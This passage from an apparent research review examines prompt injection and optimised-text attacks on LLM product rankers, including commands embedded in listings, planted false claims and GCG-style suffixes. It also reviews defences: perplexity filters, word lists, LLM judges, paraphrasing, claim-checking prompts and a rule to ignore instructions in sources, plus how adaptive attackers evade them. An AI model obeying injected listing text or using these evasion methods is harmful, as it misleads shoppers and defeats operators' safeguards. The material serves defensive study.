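Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces the weight of whatever comes last in the prompt. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training, in which the model filled in missing stretches of text, may have taught it to detect passages that don't belong, but they test neither idea. Flan-T5 is the only encoder-decoder family in the study and dates from 2022, so it also differs from Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in its training data and in how developers taught it to follow instructions. It may just be less likely to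 follow an unfamiliar command. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training both kinds of model on the same data and instructions.

Using a mixture-of-experts architecture made almost no difference. The attacks succeeded 85 per cent of the time on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and 84 per cent of the time on Qwen3-32B.

Rankers that resist commands can still respond to other kinds of added text. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) attacked monoT5, a pointwise ranker built on the same kind of encoder-decoder as Flan-T5. Its prompt ends with the word "Relevant", and its score for a passage is the probability that the next word is "true". They added words from this prompt to passages and reranked 1,000 candidates per query.

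The ranker monoT5 seems to respond to a pattern that resembles its prompt rather than to the meaning of the added words. On the base-sized model, "relevant" followed by "true" raised passages by 31 places on average, "relevant" followed by "false" raised them by 47, and the unrelated word "information", with a colon to match the prompt's layout, raised them by 57. These are the best results over several positions and numbers of repetitions, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a single guess. The order still makes little sense if the model was following the meaning, because "true" should then help and "false" should hurt.

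The effect of an added word depended on the model. Adding only "relevant" raised passages by 64 places on the base model but lowered them by 4 on the largest, which responded to "important" instead. When language models rewrote passages to include such words naturally, the average gain was much smaller, at most about three places.

### Text that divides LLM rankers from cross-encoders

Nimase and colleagues scored the edited product texts from their benchmark on four LLM rankers and on BGE, a cross-encoder. Unlike the LLM rankers, BGE receives no instructions. They report the results as normalized rank gains.

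| Added or rewritten text | Range over four LLM rankers | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 0.071 to 0.177 | −0.103 |
| Statistics | 0.048 to 0.149 | −0.029 |
| Summary written for an LLM | 0.079 to 0.146 | 0.288 |
| StealthRank | 0.005 to 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Zero-shot snippet | 0.053 to 0.064 | 0.135 |
| TAP | 0.096 to 0.187 | 0.129 |

Quotations moved products up on every LLM ranker and down on the cross-encoder. StealthRank gained more on the cross-encoder, which it never targeted, than on any LLM ranker, including the one whose weights it used. Nimase and colleagues suggest that StealthRank's text happens to repeat product words such as "blender", and that the summaries do well because they restate the product type. The query only asked for a blender, so either would make an item look like a closer match. A quotation from a satisfied customer adds words unrelated to the query.

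They did not test this by adding the product word alone, but Tamber and Lin (2025) ran a similar experiment on other models in *Illusions of Relevance*. They inserted the query three times into randomly chosen passages, nearly all unrelated to it. Four rerankers that score one passage at a time put the altered passage first among 100 candidates in 16 to 29 per cent of cases. When asked to grade the same kind of passage from 0 to 3, GPT-4o never gave a 2 or a 3, and Llama-3.1-8B did so less than 1 per cent of the time. A first place and a high grade are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that repeated query words fool older rerankers far more than they fool LLMs.

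The LLM judges had a different weakness in that they often gave high grades to relevant passages containing unrelated text. When Tamber and Lin added an unrelated sentence to the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave the passage full marks 53 per cent of the time and at least a 2 in 98 per cent of cases. With two unrelated sentences, the rates were slightly higher. A good grade may be reasonable because the passage still answers the query, but the results suggest that padding a relevant listing with other material would do little to lower its grade. Larger retrievers and rerankers were not consistently more resistant either.

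The ranker's feedback gave TAP a large lead over the zero-shot snippet on Llama-3.1-8B, but TAP did no better than the snippet on the cross-encoder. TAP's search seems to find something besides ordinary product relevance that LLM rankers respond to and this cross-encoder does not.

This does not make the cross-encoder a standard for correct ranking. It is a single model with its own weaknesses, and it ignores a customer's verdict that a shopper might reasonably care about.

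### Patterns, commands and claims

Three mechanisms could produce these gains in rank. The added tokens may form a pattern that makes the target's name a likely next output, regardless of what they mean to a reader. The ranker may follow the item's text as an instruction. Or it may treat a claim in the text as evidence that the item is good.

STS searches for token patterns, and its results with two coffee machines are the best evidence that such patterns can work on an LLM ranker. Studies of nonsensical prompts found that removing a single token often destroys their effect, which suggests that the exact tokens matter. Parry and colleagues' result with "false" shows a pattern overriding meaning, but in a small specialised ranker. There is little evidence from current LLM rankers. The gradient attacks gained almost nothing in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, where the prompt differed from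 the one used in the search. The patterns may have been tuned too closely to the search prompt, or the attacks may never have found a strong pattern.

The evidence for obedience is much stronger. The commands in Yin and colleagues' tests contain no information about the query and no praise, yet they change large models' rankings almost every time. The wording also matters. In pairwise ranking, Qwen3-1.7B followed the task-replacing command in nearly all trials but the redefinition in only 3 per cent, so a strange, official-looking block of text was not enough on its own. Some optimised text probably works in the same way. TAP's texts often include requests to the ranker, and Nimase and colleagues print a StealthRank text whose garbled wording ends in a direct instruction. In StealthRank's ablation, texts optimised for rank alone usually contained promotional words or words about ranking.

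The simplest explanation for why plain rewrites work is that the rankers accept the claims in them. Added quotations and statistics raised items on all four LLM rankers, even though they contain no commands. RAF's invented book prize also fits this explanation. But the rankers could be responding to the look of evidence rather than its content, in which case quotations and percentages about a product's packaging might also raise its listing. Nimase and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Wan and colleagues (2024), in which features such as scientific references had little effect on how language models judged contested questions.

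Experiments on the same optimised texts could separate the mechanisms, because each predicts a different response to an edit:

| Change to the experiment | If a token pattern is responsible | If the ranker obeys a command | If the ranker accepts a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the added text but keep its meaning | gain mostly disappears | gain remains | gain remains |
| Have the ranker answer with arbitrary labels instead of names | gain mostly disappears | gain remains | gain remains |
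| Reverse the meaning: ask for last place, or criticise the item | little change | item falls | item falls |
| Delete requests to the ranker and keep the claims | hard to predict | gain disappears | gain remains |

Rewording takes the least effort of these tests, but it has to preserve the meaning, which is difficult when the text is gibberish. Changing the answer format avoids that problem. If the string attached to the ColdBrew Master works by making the ranker more likely to output the machine's name, it should have little effect when the ranker has to answer with letters randomly assigned to the products on each run.

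Deleting the commands from the adversarial text would be most useful for TAP, whose texts mix commands and praise. If the praise alone kept most of the gain, telling the ranker to ignore instructions in product descriptions would do little to stop the attack. To test whether the content of the praise matters, one could then compare a quotation about the quality of the coffee with one of equal length about the colour of the box. A query with a checkable criterion, such as price, would provide another test.

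## Detecting and blocking optimised text

A shop can screen item texts before the ranker receives them, or change how the ranker uses them. Researchers have mostly tested screening, with three kinds of filter: perplexity thresholds, lists of promotional words, and language models that classify texts as manipulative or not.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters date from 2023, when the main worry was GCG suffixes that made chatbots answer harmful requests. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed one, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions. One rejects a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The other splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold.

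Scoring text in windows matters most for long listings, where an ordinary description can lower the average score enough to hide a garbled suffix. The windows covering the suffix still score high.

Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the highest value they found in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so neither filter rejected any of those requests. Both filters caught practically every GCG suffix, but they also rejected ordinary instructions from another collection. On average across five scoring models, the whole-prompt filter rejected 6 per cent of these instructions and the windowed filter rejected 9 per cent. With two of the models, the windowed filter rejected about 15 and 16 per cent. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one in ten harmless queries, and suggest passing suspicious prompts to other checks instead.

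Honest text can have high perplexity for trivial reasons. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. Averaging perplexity over a long listing would hide one typo, but averaging over a ten-token window would not. A strict filter could therefore penalise careless spellers and people writing in a second language, while still accepting false claims that are fluently written.

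Large collections also contain plenty of strange text already. The tokens that Li and colleagues added to hide documents from a retriever raised perplexity, but no altered document exceeded the highest perplexity among the roughly 50,000 originals. A perplexity cutoff strict enough to remove 100 of the originals would still have missed most of the altered documents.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), a study of planted documents that lead a model to false answers, reports a similar overlap. A threshold low enough to catch most planted texts also flagged a large share of clean ones. This evidence is weaker because the paper names OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model behind its perplexity figures, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens without assigning the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

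For ranking attacks, Nimase and colleagues divide the perplexity of each edited description by that of the original. The average ratio is 9.0 for STS, 4.3 for StealthRank and 1.6 for RAF. It is below 1 for TAP, the zero-shot snippet and the six strongest plain rewrites, which means these edits make a listing more predictable than the original. Any perplexity threshold that removed these edited listings would also remove many of the originals.

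RAF is a borderline case. Its ratio was 0.99 on one dataset, and a harmless rewriting style that adds unusual words reached 1.60 on another. The ratio also makes the filter look better than it is, because a shop can compute the ratio only with an earlier, clean version of the listing. For a new listing, the shop has to use absolute perplexity, which varies with the product and the writer. Nimase and colleagues don't report how many texts an absolute threshold would catch.

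### Word lists and LLM judges

The keyword filter in GEO-BENCH flags any description that contains one of 24 words or 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". It ignores capitals, punctuation and context. "Guarantee" is on the list, so the filter flags a description that mentions a coffee machine's two-year guarantee. About 6 per cent of the original descriptions contain a listed word or phrase.

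A longer list of promotional words and phrases can catch attacks built to avoid a shorter one. StealthRank penalises seven words and 22 phrases, and in Tang and colleagues' tests about 22 per cent of its texts contained one of them. GEO-BENCH's longer list flagged 54 per cent. The comparison is rough because the products and searches differed, but it suggests that StealthRank avoids particular words rather than promotional language in general.

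An LLM judge reads for meaning instead. In GEO-BENCH, Qwen2.5-14B receives one description at a time and answers whether it contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than to inform a buyer. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$s=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

The shop flags every description that scores above a threshold. Nimase and colleagues set the threshold so that the judge flagged 6 per cent of the original descriptions, the same share as the word list.

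They also report the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edited description scores higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The judge has an AUROC of 0.91 for Content Improvement, the strongest plain rewriting style, but flags only 31 per cent of those rewrites at the chosen threshold.

A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 90 out of 100 originals score 0.01, the other ten score 0.5, and every edited text scores 0.1. An edited text scores higher than an original 90 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. But to flag no more than 6 per cent of the originals, the threshold has to be above 0.5, and the filter catches none of the edits. A few honest listings that look very promotional are enough to raise the threshold above the scores of all the moderately promotional texts.

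The way GEO-BENCH averages its results adds to the gap. Nimase and colleagues compute the AUROC within each dataset and then average the results, but they use one threshold for all five datasets. A judge that separates edits from originals well in every dataset can still do badly with a shared threshold if its scores are higher in some datasets than in others.

### How much promotion gets past the filters

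The share of texts that a filter flags doesn't show how much promotion it prevents, because it may flag mainly the edits that failed. Nimase and colleagues therefore calculate residual gain. They put the original description back wherever the filter flags an edit, so that edit gains nothing, and average the normalized rank gain again:

$$\mathrm{NRG}_{\text{residual}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-f_i)\,\mathrm{NRG}_i$$

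Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the filter flags edit *i* and 0 if it doesn't. As before, they take the average within each dataset first. The last column of the table is for both filters together, counting an edit as flagged if either filter flags it. For this combination they allowed 10 per cent of the originals to be flagged.

| Method | Judge flags | Word list flags | Gain before filtering | Gain after judge | Gain after word list | Gain after both |
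|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 100% | 3% | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| StealthRank | 100% | 54% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RAF | 55% | 21% | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Zero-shot snippet | 15% | 37% | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| TAP, texts by Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 44% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, texts by Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 43% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
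| Content Improvement | 31% | 74% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 76% | 40% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 74% | 19% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 31% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The filters stop the gradient attacks, which had little effect in this benchmark even without filtering. They are much less effective against TAP. With Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker model, TAP moved 22 per cent of its targets to first place without filtering and 11 per cent with both filters in place.

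TAP works about equally well with either attacker model, but the judge flags 60 per cent of the texts that Llama wrote and only 22 per cent of those that Qwen wrote. The judge and the Qwen attacker are the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the judge may be less likely to flag text like its own. Alternatively, Qwen may write subtler copy than Llama, which is a smaller model. Nimase and colleagues used only one judge, and scoring the same texts with a judge from another model family would help to separate these two explanations.

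The judge tends to flag the Content Improvement rewrites that promoted their targets least. If its flags were unrelated to a rewrite's success, Content Improvement would keep about 69 per cent of its gain, or 0.086, but it keeps 0.108. The word list tends to catch the more effective rewrites. It leaves 26 per cent of the rewrites in place, which on the same assumption would preserve a gain of about 0.033, but the remaining gain is 0.015. The superlatives that trigger the list may be part of what moves the ranker.

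The word list and the judge complement each other because they catch different rewrites. The judge usually flags rewrites full of statistics, which rarely contain a listed word, and the word list catches most Content Improvement rewrites, which the judge often accepts. Rewrites in an authoritative tone often pass both filters, and they keep half of their ranking gain when the two are combined.

### The cost to honest sellers

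A threshold that works for one catalogue can wrongly flag many unedited descriptions in another. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold on four of five datasets, aiming to flag 5 per cent of the originals, and then applied it to the one left out. The judge flagged 13 of the 30 unedited descriptions (43 per cent) when that dataset was the three catalogues released with STS, but none when it was the 399 shortened product pages.

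Setting one threshold for all the data doesn't solve the problem. If the threshold is set so that the judge flags at most 5 per cent of all the originals combined, the large dataset of product pages largely determines it, and the judge flags 37 per cent of the descriptions in the STS catalogues. The word list flagged none of the originals in those catalogues but 20 per cent of those in the dataset that includes news and debate articles, where words such as "first" and "must" are common.

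Nimase and colleagues recommend setting thresholds separately for each catalogue. To do that, a shop needs a sample of listings it knows to be clean, but an existing catalogue may already contain manipulated ones. Including them in the sample would make the threshold too high.

Even a steady false-positive rate of 6 per cent can mean that most flagged listings are honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listings contain optimised text. If the judge catches 60 of them and flags 6 per cent of the other 9,900, or 594, about nine in ten flagged listings are honest. If 2,000 listings contained optimised text, the judge would flag 1,200 of them and 480 honest ones at the same rates, and the honest share of flagged listings would fall to 29 per cent. What a shop can reasonably do with a flag therefore depends on how common manipulation is, which GEO-BENCH doesn't measure.

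### Advertising and manipulation look alike

The judge has to classify a text by its purpose, but its only input is the text itself. A claim that a blender outperforms its competitors could come from a TAP search, a copywriter or an enthusiastic small-business owner. An invented customer quotation looks the same as a real one. The judge's instructions also list exaggerated promotional claims as one sign of manipulation, so some ordinary advertising counts as manipulation by definition.

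The false-positive rates cover only descriptions that nobody had edited for the benchmark, many of which are short and factual. The judge flagged 76 per cent of the descriptions rewritten to include quotations, so it would probably flag many honest listings that quote real customers. Its false-positive rate of 6 per cent doesn't include those listings.

The judge doesn't seem to flag text merely because a machine wrote it. Its AUROC is 0.47, no better than chance, for two rewriting styles that only make a description more fluent or simpler, and those styles barely changed the rankings. None of the 15 methods had both an average gain of at least 0.05 and an AUROC below 0.70. The persuasive content that raises an item's rank also makes the judge more likely to flag it, and honest sellers use persuasive content too.

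Human readers might notice things that the judge misses, but the evidence is thin. Xing and colleagues showed people anonymous pairs of texts from RAF and StealthRank, in random order. Readers more often chose RAF's text as more fluent and more persuasive, and StealthRank's as more manipulative. The paper's text doesn't give the number of participants.

The evaluation compared RAF's text with StealthRank's, which has broken grammar, so the result is weak evidence of whether shoppers or moderators would notice RAF's text in a real listing. Comparing it with ordinary product copy would test that. Jin and colleagues made such a comparison for CORE's invented reviews, and their 20 readers suspected manipulation only slightly more often in the reviews than in normal listings.

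### Phrases that recur across a catalogue

Some attacks are easier to detect across many listings than in any one of them. Xing and colleagues found that RAF sometimes uses the same few phrases for different products. For example, an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker could both be given a "stainless steel body" or a "user-friendly interface". Each phrase looks harmless in its own listing. RAF optimises each product separately, and nothing in its loss discourages repetition.

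Xing and colleagues suggest looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Software could list every run of, say, five words in the catalogue and count how many sellers use each one. It wouldn't need a language model or a judgement about anyone's intentions.

They did not test such a check, and its false-alarm rate could be high because many coffee machines do have stainless steel bodies, retailers copy the manufacturer's wording, and sellers who use the same writing tool may get similar sentences. Looking for phrases that suddenly spread through recently edited listings would make more sense, especially where the phrases don't match the products. The check would also miss a seller who promotes one product with wording that nobody else uses.

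### Changing what the ranker does with the text

Filters act before the ranking. The operator can also try to make the ranking itself less sensitive to what a seller writes.

The simplest defence is to average rankings over shuffled lists. This should stop text that works only in one list order, such as the first version of STS for the QuickBrew Express. But attackers can also shuffle the list while optimising their text, and TAP's gain of 0.179 in GEO-BENCH was already measured over ten orders.

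Another possible defence is to rewrite every description before ranking. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, the attack's success rate fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as without a suffix. On Guanaco-7B, it fell from 96 to 33 per cent, compared with 31 per cent without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests by about 10 to 15 per cent. They also tried splitting words into unusual tokens, which disrupts a suffix without changing its letters, and this reduced the success rate to about 52 per cent on both models.

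Paraphrasing product descriptions should probably break up optimised token patterns but leave in place false claims, such as an invented prize or an untrue comparison. The paraphrasing model might also polish some descriptions more than others, which matters because rewriting alone is enough to change a product's rank.

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to ignore them. This is slow with gradient attacks, since one GCG string can take hours to find. Jain and colleagues instead used handwritten harmful requests and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse them. GCG suffixes still succeeded 95 to 96 per cent of the time, as they had before. A harsher version of the training left the model repeating the same word.

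Each plain rewrite or zero-shot snippet takes one call to a language model, so an operator could generate thousands of them as training examples for a ranker. Choosing the correct ranking for each example is harder, because a ranker trained to ignore all edits would also ignore honest improvements.

### Instructions, evidence and product facts

Many attacks put commands in product descriptions, so an obvious defence is to tell the ranker to treat item text as data, never as instructions. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this and four other prompt-level defences on product recommendations.

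The researchers wrote 600 shopping queries with checkable requirements, covering six kinds of product, including baby monitors and office chairs. For each query, the model received a shortlist of products and several sources about them. The target was a product that fitted the query less well than the best option, and often failed a firm requirement. GPT-5.5 rewrote one source that the target's seller supposedly controlled, using patterns such as a misleading FAQ or a seller's page disguised as an independent buyer's guide. The other sources stayed truthful. The rewritten sources contained planted false and misleading claims, but their text was not optimised by searching against the ranker.

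The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three, averaged over the eight most realistic patterns. The control is a truthful rewrite in the same format.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rewrite | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Attack, no defence | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore instructions in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
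| Weigh all sources against each other | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Give reasons and cite sources | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Check each claim before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Telling the model to ignore instructions made almost no difference. Wen and colleagues explain that most of the strong patterns distort the evidence rather than rely on commands. The defence was also only a sentence in the prompt, so designs that separate instructions from data more firmly might still work.

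The most effective condition required the model to list the evidence for and against each important claim about a product before ranking the products. This reduced the flawed product's share of top-three places by 39 percentage points on Qwen and 18 on Devstral. Asking only for reasons and citations was unreliable. On Gemma, it reduced the flawed product's appearances but also cut the overall ranking quality score from 69 to 40 out of 100.

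All of these figures remain far above the control. One reason is that the models sometimes identify a problem without acting on it. Gemma ranked the target in the top three 93 per cent of the time when it missed the target's main flaw, and still did so 59 per cent of the time when it identified the flaw.

The attack does harm mostly by adding a bad recommendation near the top. On Gemma, at least one of the most suitable products was still in the top three in 68 per cent of attacked cases, compared with 71 per cent under the truthful control. But the first recommendation broke a firm requirement in 76 per cent of attacked cases, up from 17 per cent.

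SafeGEO gives clearer evidence of ranking mistakes by models than most ranking experiments. Its queries set checkable criteria, the product's real attributes stay fixed, and the prompt includes truthful sources, so the model has enough information to identify the false claim. However, SafeGEO tests the defences only on attacked cases, so the results don't show whether claim checking would lower the ranking of honestly described products with little documentation.

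Software could enforce some requirements without relying on the model. If a shopper sets a limit of $100, the shop can use the price field to remove the $199 ColdBrew Master, and nothing in the description can bring it back. This works only if the requirement matches a field, and qualities such as good coffee or ease of use may not have one. The shop must also set or verify the field itself, because sellers supply much of the structured data.

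### Filters tested on false answers

*SafeGEO* and GEO-BENCH test which products a model recommends. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) instead tests whether a planted web page can make a search model state something false. It doesn't measure rank, but it does test filters on fluent, misleading text.

The benchmark has 247 queries, each with five web pages. For each query, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one page in two ways. The honest version improves the page's structure and style but keeps its facts, and the dishonest version adds a false claim backed by invented experts or studies. Zheng and colleagues kept only queries for which both versions passed checks on length, perplexity and naturalness, which left little for crude filters to detect.

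Without a filter, the average attack success rate over three open models was 55.7 per cent, counting a hedged answer as half a success. Two general safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, reduced it to 54.0 and 52.5 per cent. They detect content such as threats or hate speech, which the planted pages do not contain. On Llama 4 Scout, Granite Guardian slightly increased the success rate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it sometimes removed clean passages that contradicted the false claim.

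In a third defence, the model checks whether the retrieved pages support its own answer. A planted page supports the false answer, so the check is unlikely to flag it. The defence lowered attack success by about five percentage points on two models, and on Llama 4 Scout it blocked 98 per cent of the answers based on clean pages.

Zheng and colleagues then trained their own small detector, C-GEO Guard, on pairs of honest and dishonest rewrites. It turns each passage into an embedding **e** and compares it with the average embedding **c**<sub>k</sub> of each of eight types of attack:

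$$\text{score}(\mathbf e)=\max_k\ \mathbf e^{\top}\mathbf c_k$$

The filter removes any passage whose score reaches a threshold. It cut attack success to 29.2 per cent, a relative reduction of 47.6 per cent, and removed only about 2 per cent of passages in both the clean and honestly optimised conditions. GEO-BENCH has no figure comparable to the 2 per cent, because it doesn't separate honest edits from dishonest ones.

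The detector, which doesn't check facts, seems to have learned how invented evidence tends to look, and that depends on who invents it. The relative reduction was 60 per cent when GPT 5.5 wrote the attacks from the original instructions, and 32 per cent with independently written instructions, which didn't require the false claim to appear at least three times. A seller's false claim about a coffee machine may look different again, and Zheng and colleagues did not test product rankings.

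### Attackers who know the defence

A filter's detection rate is measured on texts whose writers usually didn't know about the filter. Once a shop deploys it, sellers have a reason to change their texts, and they will keep using the ones that get through. Nimase and colleagues point out that such adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken detection defences in other areas of machine learning. They did not optimise any attack against their judge and warn that its detection rates may be optimistic. Zheng and colleagues leave testing against attackers who know about their detector to future work. *SafeGEO* tested all its defences on the same fixed set of attacked texts.

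Jain and colleagues ran adaptive tests, with mixed results. When they optimised GCG for low perplexity as well as a harmful answer, it could not achieve both, and its success soon fell to the level of a request with no suffix. They suggested that perplexity filters might therefore work better for text than similar defences had for images, but cautioned that search methods could improve. StealthRank and RAF later combined a ranking loss with a fluency term, and RAF's perplexity came close to that of ordinary copy. Paraphrasing was a less secure defence, as an adversarial string survived intact in a demonstration with a known, open paraphrasing model.

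An adaptive test for a ranking filter would give the attacker full knowledge of the filter and a fixed budget of queries or computing time. It would measure the ranking gain the attacker still achieves and the share of honest listings the filter flags. The budget matters because a defence that doesn't stop attacks can still be worthwhile if it greatly increases the queries or computing time they need. Jain and colleagues allowed 513,000 model evaluations, a heavy computing load for a single seller. TAP needed an average of 74 rankings per product in GEO-BENCH, so the attack could remain practical even if a filter multiplied that number many times.

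Testers also have to decide how much an attacker could realistically know. Jain and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge is too strict a test for many commercial systems, which keep their filters' weights secret. Secrecy offers less protection in a marketplace, where sellers can see whether the shop accepts a listing and how high it ranks.
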